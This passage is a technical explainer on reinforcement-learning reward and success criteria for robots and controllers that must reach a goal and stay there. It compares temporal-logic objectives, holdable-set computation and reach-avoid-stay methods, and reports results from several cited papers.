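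Shukla and colleagues report both "success once" and "success at end" for the same policies, and their appendix explains why the two differ. The table shows some results from the training apartments, as percentages of all runs.

| Subtask | Success once | Success at end | Result lost after success | Too much collision force after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse, pick up | 81.75 | 73.41 | 0.20 | 8.13 |
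| TidyHouse, place | 65.77 | 55.65 | 0.30 | 9.82 |
| SetTable, place | 73.31 | 68.35 | 0.69 | 4.27 |
| SetTable, close drawer | 88.79 | 88.79 | 0 | 0 |
| SetTable, close fridge | 86.81 | 25.00 | 0 | 61.81 |

The robot rarely dropped an object after picking it up, and objects rarely left their goal after a successful placement. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from a safety limit on the total force of the robot's collisions. This total never goes down, so a robot that exceeds the limit can't meet the success condition again. For the fridge door, the gap is 62 points, even though the door never came open again after a success.

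A gap between success once and success at end therefore doesn't always mean the robot undid its work. In a whole task, moving on at the first success also prevents many of these collisions, because the policy stops pushing on the door.

Losses after success are rare partly because the success condition is strict. A placement succeeds only if the object is within 15 centimetres of the goal once the robot has let go of it and returned its arm to rest. In 5.85 percent of TidyHouse placing runs, the object reached the goal region but rolled or fell out before the robot had returned to rest, so the run failed. These failures were about 20 times as common as losses after success. A test that checked only the object's position would have counted these failures as successes.

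These figures come from runs of a single subtask, so they don't measure how often the robot later knocks over the bowl while carrying the apple. As described, the score for a whole task requires each subtask to succeed in turn but doesn't include a final check that earlier objects are still in place.

### Better subtasks that fit together worse

Improving one subtask can also make the next one harder. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits robot tasks into short actions such as reaching, grasping and moving. A planner chooses the next action, and a vision-language-action model carries it out.

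In reinforcement learning, each subtask starts from a stored set of states in which it would normally begin. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it meets the subtask's condition at any step, and the episode then ends. This first-arrival reward, which has no discounting, gives the robot no reason to finish in a state that suits the next subtask.

The stored states come from demonstrations or from the policies before this training. As a policy improves, it may begin to use a different grip at the end, approach an object from another side or leave it slightly out of place. The next policy was trained from the old states and may fail when it starts from the new ones. Lei and colleagues found that improving subtasks individually could make them work worse together, sometimes reducing success on the whole task.

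To address this, they run the trained policies in sequence, save the states in which each subtask succeeds, and use these as starting states for another round of training. They report that this recovered improvements in whole-task success that the old states alone didn't produce, but they give no figures.

This adapts the later policy to the way the earlier one finishes, whereas Serris and colleagues train the agent to arrive in a state that suits the next goal. Training the later policy from new starting states is enough if it only lacks practice with an unfamiliar grip, but it can't help a car that has come through the doorway too late to turn, because no policy can reach the desk from there.

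Splitting up a task creates difficulties besides handoffs. When Lei and colleagues added a planner to two models trained in the usual way, success on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer LIBERO tasks, fell from 92.0 to 80.2 percent for one and from 92.4 to 80.4 percent for the other. With models trained to follow subtask instructions and report their progress to the planner, success rose to 95.6 and 97.2 percent. These tests changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of better handoffs.

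### Leaving a place and undoing a result

In SetTable, the robot has to leave the table after putting the bowl down, but the bowl has to stay. The same task also includes results that should last only for a while:

| Condition | How long it has to last |
|---|---|
| The drawer is open | Until the robot has taken out the bowl |
| The gripper is holding the bowl | Until the bowl is on the table |
| The bowl is on the table | Until the end of the task |
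| The drawer is closed again | Until the end of the task |

Neither success once nor success at end works for all four conditions. A perfect run finishes with the drawer closed and the gripper empty, so it would fail the first two conditions if the test checked them at the end. But if the test checks only whether each condition held at some point, a robot could knock the bowl off the table while closing the drawer and still pass. The test has to check temporary conditions at the step where the robot needs them, and lasting ones at the end.

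The same applies to rewards. Rewarding the robot for every time step the drawer is open would discourage it from closing the drawer, just as rewarding it for every time step in a doorway would discourage it from going through.

Lei and colleagues tested a real robot on a task that required it to undo its own work. It had to stack a red cube on a yellow one, put the red cube back, and then stack the yellow cube on the red one. After the second step, the table looks much as it did at the start, so the current camera image doesn't show which stack comes next. A model trained on the whole task succeeded in 1 of 20 trials. The system with a planner that kept track of completed steps succeeded in 13.

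## Requiring an agent to reach a goal and stay there

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about when a condition has to hold, such as "the drawer stays open until the robot has taken out the bowl". If g stands for "the agent is in the goal region", four forms matter here:

- **Eventually g:** g holds on at least one step.
- **Always g:** g holds on every step, starting now.
- **Always eventually g:** however late it is, g will hold again on some later step.
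- **Eventually always g:** from some step onwards, g holds on every step.

"Eventually g" describes an achievement goal, which the agent has to reach but doesn't have to keep, while "always g" describes a maintenance goal, which has to hold throughout. If the agent starts outside the goal region and has to reach it and stay there, the right formula is "eventually always g". *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) defines a goal set this way, as a region that the system "must eventually reach and remain in".

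Four runs in the A/B world show the differences:

| Run | Eventually g | Always eventually g | Eventually always g | Always g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A, then the dead end | Yes | No | No | No |
| Go to B, then keep stepping off and back | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Go to B and stay | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start at B and stay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) describes a physical counterpart to the second run. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration, and its goal is to reach a single position, at any speed. A controller that minimises the arrival time makes the object cross the goal, turn round and cross it again, in an endless loop.

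*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) uses a standard way to turn such statements into scores for a whole run. If each step scores 1 inside the goal region and −1 outside, the score for "eventually g" is the highest step score, and the score for "always g" is the lowest. For "eventually always g", each step gets the lowest score from that step onwards, and the run's score is the highest of these. An agent that leaves the goal region on every hundredth step scores −1 on this last measure, although its sum of rewards would be almost as high as that of an agent that never leaves.

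### Which goal states the agent can hold

To be sure of satisfying "eventually always g", the agent has to reach a state from which it can stay in the goal region. A designer who knows how the world works can find all these states by elimination:

1. List every state in the goal region.
2. Delete each state from which no action is sure to lead to a state on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until a full pass deletes nothing.

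The remaining states form the largest holdable set. In the A/B world, the list starts as A and B. Every action at A leads to the dead end, so the first pass deletes A. B has an action that keeps the agent in place, so it stays on the list. The second pass deletes nothing, and the holdable set is B alone.

Some regions take more passes. Suppose A is a chain of three goal states, A1, A2 and A3, that leads to the dead end whatever the agent does. The first pass deletes only A3, because A1 and A2 still lead to states on the list. The second deletes A2 and the third deletes A1. In general, if a state survives n passes, an agent starting there can guarantee at least n more steps in the region.

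Every state left at the end has an action that is certain to lead to another remaining state, so the agent can stay in the goal forever by choosing such actions. It can't guarantee this from a deleted state. Reaching the remaining states, which form the holdable set, is therefore necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the agent can stay.

The designer can then go back to rewarding first arrival, with the holdable set as the new goal. Going to A is now worth 0 and going to B is worth 0.656, so the agent goes to B even if its episodes end on arrival. It still has no incentive to stay there, so a second controller must take over and choose the actions that kept B in the set.

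For a moving object, the holdable set consists of combinations of position and speed. Suppose the fingertip has a tolerance of 1 centimetre and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. It can enter at the edge of its 2-centimetre region at up to about 0.45 metres per second and still stop inside. At the centre, the limit is about 0.32 metres per second. Vasan and colleagues' near-zero-velocity condition allows only the slowest of these states, so it is stricter than necessary.

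The requirement to be "sure" in the second step can shrink the set a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (Chenevert, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cart that can accelerate or brake by up to 3 units. A disturbance can push it by up to 2, so it can rely on only 1 unit of braking. The target is 2 units wide, and the highest speed at which the cart can enter and be sure of stopping inside is 2, compared with about 3.5 without the disturbance.

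Elimination can also delete everything on the list. In the bit-flipping task, this happens on the first pass because every action leaves the target pattern. If the staying action at B had a 1 percent chance of moving the agent back a step, the first pass would delete B too, even though an agent that always returned at once would be at B about 99 percent of the time. The method works better for limited disturbances that the agent can counteract than for occasional slips that it can't prevent.

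### Learning the holdable set

Going through every state is practical only for small systems. Standard methods that divide the state space into a grid can handle at most about five continuous variables, according to So and Fan. Chenevert and colleagues train neural networks to do the same job for larger systems. Their task is reach-avoid-stay, in which the agent has to reach a target, avoid obstacles and remain in the target despite any disturbance within set limits.

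The first network learns which states the agent can hold. Let b(x) be positive if state x is inside the target and clear of obstacles, and negative if x is outside the target or inside an obstacle. The network learns a value H that satisfies

H(x) = min{b(x), γH(x′)}

where x′ is the next state after the best action and the worst disturbance. The minimum does the work of the deletions, because one bad state in the future is enough to make H negative now. With scores of 1 and −1 and a discount of 0.9, H is −1 at the dead end and −0.9 at A. At B it is 0, the only solution of H = min{1, 0.9H}. H is 0 in every state the agent can hold and negative everywhere else.

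A second network learns to reach the holdable set. It can't use H as its score, because a value of 0 stays 0 after discounting, however late the agent arrives. Chenevert and colleagues therefore replace H inside the holdable set with a positive score, which the discount reduces the longer the agent takes to arrive. In the A/B world, going from the start to B is then worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and no route through A has a positive value.

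In an example from So and colleagues, an agent can choose either of two states on each step and must eventually reach state 1. Without discounting, it has no incentive to hurry. Waiting one more step doesn't lower the best score it can still get, so waiting is always among the best actions, but an agent that always waits never reaches state 1. To fix this, So and colleagues add a timer to the state, set to the shortest time in which the best score is possible.

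Chenevert and colleagues trained both networks with deep deterministic policy gradient, a method that learns a value estimate and a policy together. Another network generated the disturbance and learned to lower the value. After training, the agent follows the reaching policy until it enters the holdable set, then switches to the staying policy.

The tests used two simulated vehicles. An air taxi has to fly to a drop-off point in wind, avoiding a building and two other aircraft. A tractor has to pull alongside a moving harvester and stay there while the harvester speeds up or slows down. The baseline used a reach-avoid method, which trains the agent only to enter the target safely. Each method started from the same 1,000 states.

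| Result | Air taxi | Tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline reached the target safely | 98.9% | 100% |
| Baseline reached it and stayed | 0% | 73.5% |
| Two-step method reached it and stayed | 93.0% | 99.3% |

In one of the baseline's failures, the tractor didn't start braking until it was in the middle of the target. The two-step policy would have braked before entering.

The test favoured the two-step method in two ways. Runs started from states where that method had predicted success. A run also failed if the vehicle left the target even momentarily, which is stricter than "eventually always g". A baseline taxi that overshot and then came back for good would have counted as a failure, so the 0 percent doesn't show that every taxi left permanently. Chenevert and colleagues did not compare the two-step method with an agent trained on a per-step goal reward.

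The learned sets correctly predicted whether the agent would succeed in 95.8 percent of taxi runs and 99.4 percent of tractor runs. The proof that the method works assumes no training error, so it doesn't cover the remaining cases. Errors in the first network also grow in the second, according to Chenevert and colleagues. The method requires knowledge of the target, the obstacles and how the system moves. It also requires training twice, which together took between four and five hours for each vehicle.

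Li, Gong and Herbert (2025), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, give a version that computes its values numerically instead of learning them. It also has two stages, but after reaching the target the system keeps moving towards the smallest set around a chosen point that it can stay inside. They criticise earlier reinforcement learning methods for not verifying the sets they learn. They demonstrate their own method on a car model with three variables, far fewer than the taxi's 18.

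### Penalising every step outside the goal

So and Fan teach an agent to stay without first finding the holdable set. Their objective is to minimise the sum

l(x₀) + l(x₁) + l(x₂) + …

where the cost l is zero in the goal region and positive outside, while never entering an unsafe state. If every step outside cost 1, even one exit per hundred steps would make the endless sum infinite. An agent with a finite total would have to stay in the region from some step on. In practice, So and Fan discount the costs by 0.97 per step to keep the values finite for their networks, which weakens this argument.

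EFPPO combines cost and safety by giving the agent a cost budget z. It trains the agent to minimise whichever is larger, the worst safety violation or the total cost minus z. The agent hurries to the goal when the budget is small and concentrates on safety when it is large. A modified version of PPO trains one policy for many budgets. For each starting state, the program then searches for the smallest budget that keeps the agent safe, and another network learns to predict that budget.

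Two of the four test systems were complex. A one-legged hopper had to bring its torso into a narrow strip without tipping over, and an F-16 fighter jet had to settle between 50 and 150 feet without leaving a flight corridor. So and Fan counted a run as stable if the system was in the goal region for the last 50 steps. The table compares EFPPO with ordinary PPO and with CPPO, which enforces safety through a penalty weight that it adjusts during training.

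| Training | Hopper safe | Hopper stable | F-16 safe | F-16 stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, cost only | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, safety penalty of weight 1 | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, safety penalty of weight 10 | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| CPPO | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |

Ordinary PPO stayed at the goal slightly more often than EFPPO, but it was never safe. Penalizing each step outside the goal was therefore enough to teach an agent to stay, and EFPPO's contribution was combining staying with safety. Some starting states may have had no safe solution, so 100 percent may not have been possible.

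The stability test is also short, lasting 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds for the F-16. A jet sinking at just under 40 feet per second would take slightly longer than that to cross the altitude band, so it could count as stable while passing through.

### Three simpler remedies

A trainer can also change only the reward or the episode ending. The next table compares three such changes with training the agent to reach the holdable set, showing which goal the best policy chooses in three variants of the A/B world. The discount is 0.9, A is 2 steps away, and the agent can wait at the start.

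| Training | A lasts 1 step, B is 5 steps away | A lasts 3 steps, B is 5 steps away | A lasts 1 step, B is 30 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends after 2 steps in a row at the goal | B | A | B |
| Reward on every step at the goal, no ending | B | B | A |
| Reward only on step 40, the last | Either | Either | Either |
| First arrival in the holdable set | B | B | B |

**Holding for N steps.** The trainer ends the episode with a success after N consecutive steps in the goal region. The state needs a counter that rises by 1 with each step inside the region and resets to 0 outside it. Without the counter, the learner can't distinguish the first step of a hold from the last, even though they have different values. A similar problem occurs when a task has a deadline but the state doesn't include the time remaining.

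Success means only that the agent stayed for N steps. An agent that can guarantee this on arrival has entered a state that remains after N − 1 passes of the elimination. If A lasts three steps, N must be at least 4 to rule it out. Even at a holdable goal, the agent can leave after step N without losing any reward. On its last counted step it only has to land somewhere in the region, which could be a state like A, and training doesn't cover what happens next.

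Successes also become rarer as N grows. If an untrained agent at the goal has a 90 percent chance of staying there each step, 39 percent of its arrivals lead to a 10-step hold, but only 4 percent lead to a 32-step hold.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues require the agent to stay at the goal for k steps in a row, without adding a counter. Their learner estimates the time until the start of a complete hold, which depends only on the future. An agent partway through a hold therefore still aims for k further steps, so it never reaches a point after which it can leave without penalty. To get more examples, the learner trains on sequences of k positions from recorded runs. The policy then uses the same position repeated k times as its goal.

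With k = 20, their cube-pushing arm almost always reached the goal and spent most of the episode there. The trainer still has to choose k, although the values 1, 20 and 32 were enough for all 12 of their tasks. Completing the hold doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay, since the humanoid sometimes left the region even at k = 32.

If the agent is rewarded for every step it spends at a goal and the episode doesn't end, it still prefers B to A only when B is not too much farther away, as in the original A/B world. If A lasts one step, B can be at most 21 steps farther away than A at a discount of 0.9, 115 steps at So and Fan's discount of 0.97, and 458 steps at 0.99.

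The reward also allows brief exits from the goal. Learning is demanding because the trainer has to simulate long stays and handle time limits correctly. Vasan and colleagues trained their contact agents with this reward, but those agents still held their target less well than the minimum-time agents.

Averaging the reward over an endless run removes the limit on how far away the goal can be. A brief visit to A scores 0, while staying at B scores 1 however far away it is. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounted training with periodic resets doesn't match statements about endless runs, and reports that an average-reward method was more effective on its benchmarks. But the average is the same whether the agent arrives on step 5 or step 5,000, and an agent that leaves for one step in every hundred still scores 0.99.

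**Rewarding only the last step.** On a run that ends, "eventually always g" is true exactly when g holds on the last step. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists being in a set at a final time as a separate task from reaching it by that time or remaining in it throughout. A reward on the last step encourages only being in the set at the final time. An agent that waits at the start and reaches A on step 40 earns as much as one that has been at B since step 5. The waiting agent needs a clock to time its arrival, and the learner has to trace a single reward back through the whole episode.

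An unpredictable ending removes this opportunity. If each step has probability 1 − γ of being the last, the expected last-step reward equals the discounted share of time spent at the goal, which is also what contrastive learning estimates. The best policies are then the same as under a per-step goal reward, so the agent again prefers A if B is too far away.
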